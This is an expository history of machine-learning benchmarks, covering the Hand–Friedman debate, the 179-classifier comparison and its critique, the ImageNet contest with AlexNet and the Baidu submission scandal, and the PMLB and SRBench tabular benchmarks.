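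Hand took ten datasets at random from a large collection of published results. For each, he compared the best reported error rate with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates classes with flat boundaries. On a dataset of image segments, always guessing the most common class gave an error of 76.0%, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method therefore achieved (76.0 − 8.3) / (76.0 − 1.4), or 91%, of the best method's improvement over guessing. The lowest figure across the ten datasets was 85%.

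Jerome Friedman, a Stanford statistician who had developed several of the newer methods, read the same table differently. In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) pointed out that the linear method made nearly six times as many mistakes as the best one on the image segments, and that its error was at least 45% higher on more than half the datasets. He had never seen a problem in which costs followed Hand's percentage. If a ZIP code reader makes twice as many mistakes, for example, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

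The two measures can differ widely, as they do on MNIST. Always guessing the most common digit gives an error of about 89%, while the linear classifier of 1999 had an error of 12% and the best network 0.7%. By Hand's measure, the linear classifier achieved about 87% of the possible improvement, yet it made 17 times as many mistakes as the best network, too many for sorting mail.

Hand accepted in his *Rejoinder* (2006) that both readings were correct and that ratios might suit ZIP codes, where he supposed the data change little. Where the data do change, he would not put much trust even in a tenfold reduction from 0.1% to 0.01%. His caution fits the results of NIST's handwriting contest, where a change of writers quadrupled one classifier's error. That difference is bigger than the one between most of the good methods on the MNIST leaderboard.

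Simple methods do not necessarily cope better with change. Friedman saw no reason why they should, and noted that most modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data, so a user who expects change can make them fit less closely. Hand had no experiment in which a simple method beat a complex one after the data had shifted. He told another critic that he was in a "Catch-22", because whatever example he gave, someone could respond by building a more elaborate model for it. The difficulty is real, but it also makes his claim hard to test. His best support came from Ross Gayler, who worked in credit scoring and reported that lenders regularly tried the new methods but rarely adopted them, although a small gain in accuracy would have been worth a lot of money. Lenders also had other reasons to prefer simple models. For example, they wanted less experienced staff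 to be able to build them reliably.

Hand and Friedman agreed that published comparisons were unreliable. Researchers know best how to tune their own method, so it tends to win. Friedman usually ignored the apparent winner and looked at how the other methods ranked, because the researchers had less of a stake in that order.

### 179 classifiers on 121 datasets

The largest comparison of the period mostly avoided that bias, because its authors were not proposing a new method. Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets. Nearly all the datasets came from UCI, after the researchers had left out the largest and those in unusual formats. These are some of the results, with the software in brackets where it matters:

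| Classifier | Average rank out of 179 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (R, tuned, parallel version) | 32.9 | 82.0% |
| Support vector machine (C) | 36.8 | 81.8% |
| Random forest (R, untuned) | 39.4 | 81.9% |
| Kernel extreme learning machine | 39.6 | 82.0% |
| Random forest (Weka, untuned) | 60.5 | 80.0% |
| C4.5 decision tree (Weka) | 87.9 | 76.2% |
| One-rule classifier (Weka) | 133.4 | 63.3% |
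| Always guessing the most common class | 154.6 | 49.2% |

A random forest trains hundreds of decision trees, each on a random sample of the rows and with a random choice of columns at each split, and combines their predictions by vote. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues called random forests "clearly the best family of classifiers", but the top-ranked forest came first on only 12 of the 121 datasets. On average, it still reached 94.1% of the best accuracy that any classifier achieved.

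Holte's result looks weaker on this larger collection. The one-rule classifier was 13 points behind C4.5 on average, compared with 5.7 points in 1993. Some datasets have as many as 100 classes, and a rule based on one column can hardly tell so many apart.

Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, checked the results and found several faults. For 102 of the datasets, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had chosen each classifier's settings by its accuracy on half of the data, then included that half in the final test data. This probably inflated the scores of classifiers with settings to tune, so comparisons with untuned ones are not quite fair. The test sets for cross-validation also overlapped. In the smallest dataset, which has ten examples, two examples appeared in three of the four test sets and six appeared in none.

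Some classifiers had also crashed on some datasets, and their original averages left those datasets out. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages for the top eight classifiers using only datasets that all eight had completed. The kernel extreme learning machine, which had crashed most often, on seven datasets, then came first with 81.84%, ahead of a random forest with 81.78%. The recalculation did not correct the tuning fault, because that would have required running the experiments again.

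The claim about families had other weaknesses. Three of the five best classifiers were random forests, but all three were the same R program with different settings. A family's average also depends on which members a study includes, and some of the neural networks were designed for speed more than accuracy.

The original study's own tests showed no significant difference between the leading forest and the support vector machine. The forest did better on 56 datasets and worse on 55. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues argued that the forest won by larger margins, but Wainberg and colleagues found that they had used figures for a different version of the forest. With the right figures, the forest's winning margins totaled 220.4 percentage points and the support vector machine's totaled 219.6, an average difference of 0.007 points over the 119 datasets that both completed.

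Demšar's formula gives a similar result. With 179 methods and 121 datasets, √(k(k + 1)/(6N)) is about 6.7. Even for a single comparison between two methods chosen in advance, with q = 1.96, the methods would have to be about 13 ranks apart for the difference to be significant. Eleven classifiers, counting the leader, are within 13 ranks of the top, and they include random forests, support vector machines, neural networks and a boosted decision tree. The true margin is wider because the datasets are not all independent. Five of the 121, for instance, involve predicting different things about the same hundred or so bridges in Pittsburgh.

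So the study and the reply leave open whether random forests are best. The larger gaps in rank are much more reliable, because none of the faults is likely to explain why all eleven leading classifiers were more than 40 places ahead of a single C4.5 tree, or why the tree was about 45 places ahead of the one-rule classifier.

The choice of software also affected the rankings. The untuned random forest in R ranked 21 places above the untuned one in Weka, another popular package. This gap was much larger than the one between the best forest and the best support vector machine. A researcher who used the Weka version as a baseline could have reported beating random forests with a method that would have lost to the R version.

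## ImageNet and its annual contest, 2007 to 2017

The UCI comparisons covered many datasets, but nearly all were too small to test LeCun and colleagues' prediction that neural networks gain most from more training data. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, made that test possible. Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher, started it at Princeton University in 2007 to collect pictures for most of the nouns in English. A yearly contest used part of the collection from 2010 to 2017.

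### Nouns, search engines and paid checkers

ImageNet's categories came from the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Words for the same thing, such as "car" and "automobile", share one entry, and the entries form a hierarchy in which a husky is a working dog, a dog, a carnivore and a mammal. WordNet has about 80,000 noun entries. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to find 500 to 1,000 photographs each for most of them.

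The researchers gathered candidate pictures from image search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr. A search engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they varied the queries. For a whippet, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they repeated searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had over 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about one search result in ten was right, so each category could be expected to yield roughly 1,000 usable pictures.

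An early plan involved checking 400 million candidate pictures three times each, which would take one person 19 years without rest at two pictures a second. The researchers instead paid people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures and the definition of a category, and marked which pictures contained the object. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, according to *Datasets*, under conditions that critics later questioned.

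Workers made mistakes and often disagreed about the finer categories, so several of them voted on each picture. The number of votes depended on the category. For each one, the researchers first had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures, and used the results to estimate how likely a picture was to belong to the category, given its votes. Two yes votes and no objections meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. A third yes vote raised the chance for a Burmese cat to 90%. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the estimated probability passed a threshold.

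A separate group of people then checked the pictures in 80 categories and judged 99.7% of them correct. A yes vote meant only that the object was somewhere in the picture, even if other objects were there too or were more prominent. Researchers who later asked stricter questions found many more faulty labels.

### The full collection and the contest's 1,000 classes

The 2009 paper described 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories and hoped for about 50 million within two years. ImageNet never got that far. Its contest used a much smaller part of it, now known as ImageNet-1k, and most papers that report results "on ImageNet" mean this subset. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the sizes of both:

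| | Full ImageNet, August 2014 | ImageNet-1k, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 21,841 | 1,000 |
| Images | 14,197,122 | 1,281,167 for training, 50,000 for validation, 100,000 for testing |
| Images per category | 650 on average | 732 to 1,300 for training |
| Overlap | Categories contain other categories | No class contains another |

*Datasets* gives about 32,000 categories for the full collection in 2011. The difference may come from categories that were in the hierarchy but had no pictures.

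The organisers, who included Li and Deng, drew the first 1,000 classes at random in 2010 and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they replaced 321 of them because entrants now had to say where in the picture an object was, which made no sense for a class such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog, to test whether classifiers could distinguish very similar things, and they have kept the same list since. *Datasets* counts 118 dog breeds and the organisers count 120, so about one class in eight is a breed of dog. Only three classes are kinds of people: grooms, baseball players and scuba divers.

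The training pictures came from the existing collection. For validation and testing, the organisers collected new pictures in the same way and divided them at random. The test pictures were therefore much like the training pictures, as with MNIST. The task was far larger than in earlier vision contests. PASCAL VOC, the European contest on which the organisers modelled theirs, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010, with a single class for all dogs.

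### Hidden labels and five guesses

Each year the organisers released the training and validation images with their labels and the test images without them, because publishing the test labels would have made it too easy to tune a method to them. Teams ran their own software, since running it all on the organisers' computers was impractical with so many images. They had about four months to upload their answers for the test images. The organisers scored these and announced the results at the end, and the best teams explained their methods at a workshop.

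After each contest, researchers could still send answers to a scoring server, but only twice a week. The organisers published the test labels for 2010 and kept all later ones secret. This is the main reason most papers report errors on the 50,000 validation images instead. A researcher comparing 30 versions of a network would need 15 weeks to get test scores for them all, but could score them on the validation images the same day. However, nothing limits how often people do this. Researchers use a validation set to choose settings, so an error measured on it after many rounds of choosing tends to be too low. Other researchers later collected new images to measure how much this reuse had mattered.

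The contest's main score was top-5 error. A classifier could name up to five classes for each picture, and its answer was right if any of them matched the label. In symbols, with N test images,

error = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is 0 if the j-th guess for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not. The minimum is 0 as soon as one of the five guesses is right.

The organisers allowed five guesses because each picture had only one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a classifier allowed only one guess could be marked wrong for correctly answering "apple". The organisers considered labelling every object in every picture too expensive. In the first two years they also calculated top-1 error and a score that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the teams in the same order,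 so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

Top-5 and top-1 error may have ranked the entries in the same order, but the error rates differed. The best entry of 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2% and a top-1 error of 47.1%. Allowing five guesses also helps with classes that are hard to tell apart, since a classifier can list five similar terriers. It barely helps a classifier that guesses at random, because five random guesses among 1,000 classes are wrong 99.5% of the time, which was the error rate of one team in 2014.

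### The winners

These are the winning top-5 errors for teams that used only the supplied training images. Russakovsky and colleagues report the results up to 2014, and Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives those for 2015 and 2017.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two American universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
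| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford (SENet) | 2.25% |

Because the list of classes changed, the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. From 2012 onwards every team was tested on the same classes and images, and the error fell to about a seventh of its 2012 level.

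Chance had little effect on the rankings. With 100,000 test images, the interval formula gives a margin of only about 0.2 percentage points for AlexNet's 16.4% error rate. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated stricter margins with the bootstrap. They drew 100,000 images at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and scored each method again, doing this at least 20,000 times. Each winner from 2012 to 2014 was significantly better than the runner-up, even at the 99.9% confidence level. In 2014, though, the bootstrap showed no significant difference between the third and fourth teams, at 8.06% and 8.11%.

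An average over 1,000 classes also hides large differences between them. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result on each class from any entry between 2012 and 2014. On 121 classes, including red foxes and stingrays, at least one entry had made no mistakes. The lowest of these best results was 59% accuracy, and the hardest classes included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants.

### AlexNet

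Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest. They entered as "SuperVision", but their network became known as AlexNet. Like LeNet-5, it was a convolutional network. It had five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The last layer has one output for each of the 1,000 classes. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters, about a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, and it learned directly from the colour values of the pixels.

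On ImageNet's results page, the team credits a few changes with making such a large network trainable. The units in older networks used a curved function that flattens at both ends, and where it is flat, training hardly changes the weights. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one, so the network trains much faster. The team also used "dropout", which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. This keeps units from depending too heavily on particular others and makes the network less likely to memorise its training images. Training took about a week on two graphics processors.

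The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had an error of 26.2%. Like nearly all the leading entries up to then, its system worked in separate stages. Researchers had designed the first stages by hand to summarise edges, colours and textures in small patches of the picture. Only the last stage, a simple linear classifier, learned from the labels. Oxford and Xerox, which came next, used similar systems and had errors of 27.0% and 27.1%. These three teams were within a point of one another, while AlexNet was almost ten points ahead of ISI.

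Sources give AlexNet's error as either 15.3% or 16.4% because the team submitted two entries. The 16.4% entry averaged the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's images. The other added two networks that were first trained on the whole ImageNet collection as of autumn 2011, which lowered the error to 15.3%. Many accounts compare 15.3% with the Tokyo team's 26.2%, but that team had no extra images, so 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare.

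AlexNet did better than the Tokyo system on nearly all categories, according to ImageNet's analysis, so the new dog breeds do not explain its lead. Krizhevsky's team also tested a network on the 2010 contest's data, which had fewer dogs and public test labels. The network's top-5 error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published result from a hand-designed system.

### Why the result convinced other researchers

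Neural networks had held the MNIST record before, but skeptics could argue that support vector machines had come close and that digits were easy to classify. Published comparisons also tended to favor the authors' own method, which they usually tuned more carefully than the others.

The contest largely removed the bias that can arise when researchers choose the dataset and run rival methods themselves. The organizers chose the dataset, no entrant had seen the test labels, and the people who entered each hand-designed system had built it and wanted it to win. AlexNet's lead over the best hand-designed system was about forty times the margin of error. The hand-designed systems had nearly stopped improving, with best errors of 28.2%, 25.8% and 26.2% over three years, although changes in the classes make that trend uncertain.

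The losing teams' later entries are good evidence that they accepted the 2012 result. In 2012 the Oxford group entered what it called a "conventional pipeline" of hand-designed features. Two years later it came second with a convolutional network of up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3%. The University of Amsterdam's error fell from 29.6% to 14.3% in a single year. Most entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and almost all did in 2014. Twenty-four teams took part in 2013, more than the 21 in the three previous contests combined.

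The contest was not necessarily the source of the ideas. *Academic competitions* (2023) describes it as a catalyst and test bed for deep learning but does not credit it with the new methods. Convolutional networks, distorted training images and training on graphics processors had all appeared in work on MNIST. The contest added a hard problem on which the methods could be compared fairly, with enough data for a large network to show an advantage.

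### Data and graphics processors

A network with 60 million parameters can easily memorise a small dataset. Even with 1.2 million images, Krizhevsky's team found that AlexNet overfitted badly without dropout, and they enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies. Such a network would almost certainly have failed to generalise if trained from scratch on a collection the size of PASCAL VOC.

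More data also means more computing. At the image size AlexNet used, one pass through the training images involves about 4,000 times as many pixel values as one pass through MNIST, and training a network takes many passes. Graphics processors, chips designed to draw images for video games, do thousands of simple calculations at once, and such calculations make up most of the work in a convolutional network.

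Neither the data nor the hardware alone explains AlexNet's lead in 2012. All the teams that year had the same 1.2 million images, yet AlexNet beat every hand-designed system by at least nine and a half points. The Amsterdam team had already used a graphics processor in 2011, to train a support vector machine for the part of the contest that involved locating objects. The scores can't show how much each ingredient contributed, because AlexNet's team changed several things at once.

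Object detection, a different task added later to the contest, allows a rough separation of the gains from data and from method. A system must find and name every object in a picture, and a higher score is better. Amsterdam's 2013 system scored 22.6%, and 26.3% when trained on the larger 2014 training set. Amsterdam's improved system, trained on the same larger set, scored 32.0%. The additional data therefore added 3.7 points and the better method 5.7.

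### The human error of 5.1%

From 2015, news reports and research papers often said that computers had overtaken people on ImageNet. These comparisons used a human top-5 error of 5.1%, which came from one person.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class. The person using it chose five classes. Untrained people did poorly, mostly because they didn't know which classes were on the list, so the researchers relied on two people who practised first. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. They needed about a minute per image on average, and several minutes for some dogs, birds and monkeys.

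On the same 1,500 images, GoogLeNet's error was 6.8%. It got 72 images wrong that the first person got right, and the person got 46 wrong that GoogLeNet got right. By the paired formula used for MNIST, the difference must be at least 1.7 × √118, or about 18, to count as real. It was 26, so this person was better than GoogLeNet at this task.

The person and GoogLeNet made different mistakes. About 37% of the person's errors came from confusing similar kinds of animal, another 24% from not thinking of the right class, and none from an object's small size. GoogLeNet had less trouble with breeds, but it often missed small or thin objects, such as sunglasses on someone standing, and often misclassified photographs with colour filters.

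The 5.1% figure is a weak estimate of human ability. It is based on 1,500 images, so its margin of error is about 1.1 points either way, and that margin covers the choice of images but not the choice of person. The two people both labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of these. Human error could therefore be given as 2.4%, 5.1% or 12.0%, depending on who does the labelling and how their answers are combined. The result also depends heavily on knowing dog breeds, which few people need in order to see well.

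By early 2015 Microsoft had reported an error of 4.94% and Google 4.8%. Both are below this person's 5.1%, but well within its margin of error. The contest winners from late 2015 onwards clearly made fewer errors than this person, though a careful team of people might still have matched some of them.

### The Baidu case

The race to get below 5% error also led to the contest's one public scandal. In January 2015 a team at the Chinese company Baidu posted *Deep Image* (Wu, 2015), and later versions of the paper reported ever lower error rates. The team claimed a record of 4.58% (The Register, 2015).

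The organisers had written that they had never had a problem with people abusing the scoring server. In May 2015 they announced that one group had used multiple accounts to get around the limit of two submissions a week, and in June they named Baidu. According to their statement, ImageNet (2015), the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of the team's submissions came within five days in March.

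Ren Wu, who led the team, denied breaking any rule. dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes his defence that the limit applied to each person and that his paper had five authors. That reading would have allowed the team about 240 submissions, more than the 200 it made. But five people could have made only ten submissions a week, which doesn't fit the 40 in March, and they would not have needed 30 accounts.

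The extra submissions could have helped even if the team never saw a label. Suppose a team submits 200 equally good networks, each with a true error of 4.6%. On 100,000 images, chance makes each measured error vary with a standard deviation of about 0.066 points. If the 200 results are independent, the lowest will on average be about 2.75 standard deviations, or 0.18 points, below the true error. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. Versions of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect of luck, but a team that uses each score to decide what to try next can gain more than one that only picks its best result. The extra submissions can't account for the whole fall from GoogLeNet's 6.7%, but they make the claim to first place unreliable.

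The organisers barred Baidu from the contest and the server for a year. The company investigated and dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". The team withdrew its paper in July. The Conversation's *AI ‘cheating’ scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* reported that others were calling the episode machine learning's "first cheating scandal". The strong reaction suggests how much companies had come to value a few tenths of a point on this test.

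### The end of the contest and the spread of pretraining

The organisers held the last contest in 2017. It could still rank the teams, because the winner's error of 2.25% was 0.7 points lower than the 2016 winner's, and the margin of error on 100,000 images was only about 0.1 points. But there was little left to gain, and it was increasingly unclear what a further gain would mean. Russakovsky and colleagues examined GoogLeNet's mistakes on the 1,500 images from the human test and attributed 24 to pictures that contained several of the listed objects. About five more images had wrong labels. Together these make up 1.9% of the images, not far below the 2017 winner's total error. Many of the mistakes that remained by then may have been disagreements with the label more than failures to recognise an object.

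By that time researchers were also using ImageNet-1k outside the contest, to pretrain networks for other tasks. Suppose a biologist has 2,000 photographs of 20 species of beetle, far too few to train a large network from scratch. The biologist can take a network already trained on ImageNet-1k and replace its last layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with a new layer that has 20. The biologist then trains the new layer on the beetle photographs, and can either leave the other layers unchanged or let them adjust slightly. Pretraining works because much of what the earlier layers have learned to detect, such as edges, textures and simple shapes, is useful for other pictures too.

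AlexNet's entry, with an error rate of 15.3%, had already used a form of pretraining, as it included two networks trained first on the full ImageNet collection. In 2013 a group at Berkeley released DeCAF, a trained network, as a general source of image features. Object detection benefited early because its training data were scarcer. R-CNN, a detection method also from Berkeley, used a network trained on ImageNet's classification images and then adjusted for detection. It scored 31.4% on the 2013 detection test, compared with 22.6% for that year's winner. Part of that gain came from a better method, but Amsterdam's 2014 system also improved, from 32.0% to 35.4%, when the team added the classification images to its training.

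Practical applications came to use ImageNet-1k usually through pretraining, according to *Datasets*. With a pretrained network, people could build good image classifiers even if they could not label a million pictures or train a network for a week. Birchfield's 2026 lecture notes teach pretraining as a standard technique and show how to load a pretrained network in one line of code.

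## PMLB and the tabular benchmarks that followed, 2017 to 2026

From 2012, image recognition researchers could all report error rates on the same ImageNet-1k pictures, but researchers working with tabular data had no common test. They used the UCI repository and several newer collections in assorted file formats, and each author still chose which datasets to report. In 2017 a team led from the University of Pennsylvania released the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark (PMLB) so that researchers could run a method on all the usual datasets with hardly more effort than on one.

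### One format for 165 datasets

Olson and colleagues wrote that many public datasets went unused because they took too much work to prepare. Papers often relied on a handful of datasets, which the authors might have picked to show their method's strengths. The team gathered 165 classification datasets from UCI, the contest site Kaggle, the KEEL collection and other sources, and stored them in the same layout. A Python user can load any dataset as a ready-to-use table with one command, and run through all 165 with a short loop. An author can still run all of them and report only some, but a sceptical reader can now easily run the rest.

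Some of the team's choices also made the data simpler than most real tables. They removed any class with fewer than ten rows. They also left out every dataset with missing values, because many standard programs cannot handle gaps and the team did not want to impose one way of filling them. Medical and financial records usually have gaps, so a PMLB score does not measure how well a method handles them.

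The team also turned words into numbers, so that "Low", "Medium" and "High" became 0, 1 and 2. This works for ordered categories, but if a column lists cities, the numbers impose an order that does not exist, and a linear classifier will treat city 1 as halfway between city 0 and city 2. In early 2026, PMLB's website still sorted columns only by the type of number they held. It labeled a column "categorical" if it held whole numbers with more than two distinct values, so a person's age in years counted as categorical.

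Most of the 165 datasets come from real problems and have fewer than 5,000 rows. The team also included simulated data, which imitate a real problem but contain a known, planted pattern, and toy data, which contain a planted pattern but do not imitate a real problem. MNIST, stored as a table with a column for each image's 784 pixels, is one of the widest datasets.

### Scoring unbalanced classes

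Plain accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose a table holds 90 healthy patients and 10 ill ones. A classifier that labels every patient healthy is 90% accurate but useless. Olson and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class. This classifier gets all of the healthy patients right and none of the ill ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A classifier that gets 81 of the healthy patients and 7 of the ill ones right has a lower accuracy, 88%, but a higher balanced accuracy, (90% + 70%)/2 = 80%.

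In this example, balanced accuracy counts a mistake on an ill patient nine times as much as a mistake on a healthy one. That is more sensible than equal weights for most diseases, but the ratio comes from the number of patients of each kind in the table rather than from the harm each mistake does, so Hand's complaint about plain accuracy also applies here. Balanced accuracy is also noisier, because the result for a single ill patient changes it by five points.

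To measure how unbalanced a dataset is, the team compared each class's share of the rows with an equal share:

I = K · Σᵢ (nᵢ/N − 1/K)²

K is the number of classes, nᵢ the number of rows in class i, and N the total number of rows. For the patients, K is 2, so an equal share would be 0.5. Each class's share differs from that by 0.4, so I = 2 × (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.64. If the two classes were the same size, I would be 0.

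The paper gives the range of I as 0 to just under 1, which is right only for two classes. With K classes, I can approach K − 1. A table with three classes containing 90%, 5% and 5% of the rows has an I of about 1.4, though its largest class is no larger than in the table of patients. Comparing I between datasets with different numbers of classes therefore requires dividing each value by K − 1.

### The 2017 experiment

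The team then tested 13 standard methods on every dataset. The methods ranged from naive Bayes, which weighs the evidence of each column separately, to gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another and trains each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. For each method, the researchers tried many combinations of settings, scored each by 10-fold cross-validation and kept the best. This took more than 5.5 million evaluations, an average of about 2,600 for each method on each dataset.

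On 87 of the datasets, at least one method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.9, and on all but two, at least one reached 0.6. The methods scored about the same on a large share of the datasets, either because the pattern was plain enough for nearly all of them to find or because the data was too noisy for any of them to find it. Such datasets are of little use for choosing between methods, even in large numbers.

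The sharpest contrasts between methods came from problems like parity5, which has five columns of zeros and ones. The task is to tell whether the number of ones in each row is odd or even. No column helps by itself, because among the rows with a one in any given column, half are odd and half are even. Naive Bayes therefore fails completely, while gradient boosting, support vector machines and nearest neighbours do well because they can use columns in combination.

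Like Holte's chess and soybean tables, parity problems separate methods well but are unnatural, and they rarely come up in practice. A researcher can use parity5 to check in seconds whether a method detects interactions between columns, but the result is almost useless to a bank choosing software for loan applications. PMLB includes both artificial problems like this one and more realistic data, so an average over all of it isn't very useful to either the researcher or the bank.

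Olson and colleagues grouped the datasets they had collected by size, number of classes, class imbalance and types of column, and found that most fell into a few groups of near-identical shape. They concluded that existing benchmarks "lack the diversity to properly benchmark machine learning algorithms", called for new datasets to fill the gaps, and proposed to avoid adding many variants of the same dataset.

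The scores are probably somewhat too high. The team chose each method's settings by its average score over the ten folds and describes no further test data, so the published scores appear to be these averages. Wainberg and colleagues found a similar fault in the comparison of 179 classifiers. As with Baidu's repeated submissions, the best of many scores is partly due to luck, and luck has a larger effect on small datasets. If a method's true accuracy were 80% under all settings, the best of 100 independent results would be about 7 points too high on 200 rows, but only 1.4 points too high on 5,000. The real excess is smaller because the results are not independent.

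The excess also differs between methods, because luck could help the linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, which had eight settings to tune, but not Gaussian naive Bayes, which had none. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation. The researcher sets one fold aside, chooses the settings by a second round of cross-validation within the other folds, and then scores the chosen version on the fold set aside. With this method, the count of 87 easy datasets might have been slightly lower, but the contrasts on parity5 are too large for it to matter. The team also scaled each column by the mean and spread of the whole dataset, including the test rows, but this uses no labels and probably had little effect.

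### Regression data and 62 versions of one formula

*PMLB v1.0* (Romano, Le and colleagues, 2020) added datasets for regression, where the task is to predict a number, such as a price, instead of a class. It also began adding a metadata file to each dataset, with its original source, its purpose and the meaning of its columns. An automatic report flags constant columns and duplicate rows. Outsiders could now follow a guide to contribute datasets and corrections.

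PMLB's regression data soon became the basis of another benchmark. Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Most programs for it start with random formulas, keep those that fit best and recombine them over many generations. Researchers used to choose which rival methods to compare theirs with. *Where are we now?* (2018) tested four such programs and ten other methods on 94 regression problems. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021), by La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, extended this to 21 methods and 252 problems under the name SRBench. The benchmark supplies no underlying formula for 122 of the problems. The others come from known equations, many of them from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. According to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), the field has broadly adopted SRBench as its standard.

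But 62 of the 122 datasets are variants of a single artificial problem, as de França (2025), in *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization*, points out. The problem goes back to Jerome Friedman, the statistician who disputed Hand's table, and its usual form is

y = 10·sin(πx₁x₂) + 20·(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The variants differ in the number of rows, the amount of noise and the number of extra columns. For example, fri_c0_500_50 has 500 rows and 50 columns to predict from. The variants came to PMLB from OpenML, a platform where researchers share datasets and results.

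Some researchers used PMLB's datasets without knowing where the data came from. *Symbolic regression outperforms other models for small data sets* (2021) compared a symbolic program with linear and tree-based models on 48 of PMLB's regression datasets. Its authors learned only by writing to PMLB's curators that 19 of the 48 were synthetic. They traced those 19 to Friedman's equation, so two-fifths of the evidence for the paper's title came from one formula.

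De França measured how much the Friedman variants affect the SRBench ranking. For each method, he counted how often it was among the five best on a dataset. Operon, the program with the best overall record, was in the top five on almost 70% of the 122 datasets. Its share was 88% on the Friedman variants and about 42% on the rest, where another program did equally well. If the variants had made up a quarter of the benchmark instead of half, Operon's overall share would have been 0.25 × 88 + 0.75 × 42, or about 54%.

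De França developed the program that tied with Operon on the other datasets, so he had some interest in showing this. But he reported that its newest versions also ranked high because of the Friedman variants, and the count of 62 is easy to check. Using Demšar's rank tests, he found that a few methods clearly led on the variants, while the top 15 methods did not differ significantly on the other 60 datasets.

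The tests assume independent datasets, though. If all 62 variants count as one, the benchmark has 61 datasets instead of 122, and the critical difference should be 41% wider. The effective number of datasets is somewhere between 61 and 122, because the variants do differ. Researchers can use them to see how a method's error grows with more noise or more useless columns. The variants are a problem only when someone averages them with the other datasets as if they were 62 different problems.

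In *Call for Action* (2025), Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues rebuilt SRBench to deal with this. The team included William La Cava, who had worked on both PMLB and the 2021 benchmark, and de França. They dropped every dataset that all the earlier methods, or a straight-line fit, could predict almost perfectly. They sorted the rest into 12 groups by size and by the earlier methods' scores, then took one dataset from each group, allowing at most three Friedman variants. They added 12 small scientific datasets, including one of Kepler's with six rows and one of Hubble's with 32. They ran 25 methods 30 times on each dataset and named no overall winner, because no method led everywhere.

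The new selection is fairer but much smaller. By Demšar's formula, 12 datasets give a critical difference more than twice as wide as 61 would. Running each method 30 times instead of 10 reduces random variation within each dataset but does not add datasets. The team accepted this limitation because they wanted to know which methods suit which problems, and 12 datasets are few enough to study one by one.

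### Trees or neural networks

Since about 2020, people who work with tabular data have argued over whether neural networks, which already dominated image recognition, are also the best choice for tables. The established favourite was gradient-boosted trees, for which XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost were widely used programs. Researchers kept proposing new network designs and reporting that these outperformed boosted trees, usually on datasets they had chosen themselves.

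OpenML's benchmarking suites were meant to take away that choice. Each suite fixes both the datasets and how they are split, whereas PMLB leaves the splitting to the user. The best known, OpenML-CC18, has 72 classification datasets with ten fixed splits each, so two groups that use it as published test on the same rows.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux built a benchmark for this dispute from OpenML's datasets. Their 2022 paper, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, reported that trees did better than networks on medium-sized tables, with about 10,000 training rows, even after many rounds of tuning the networks. One reason the paper gave is that tables often contain useless columns, which reduce a network's accuracy more than a tree's. Another is that the quantity to be predicted often jumps at a threshold, such as an age limit. A tree can represent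 a jump with a single yes-or-no test, while a network tends towards smooth curves.

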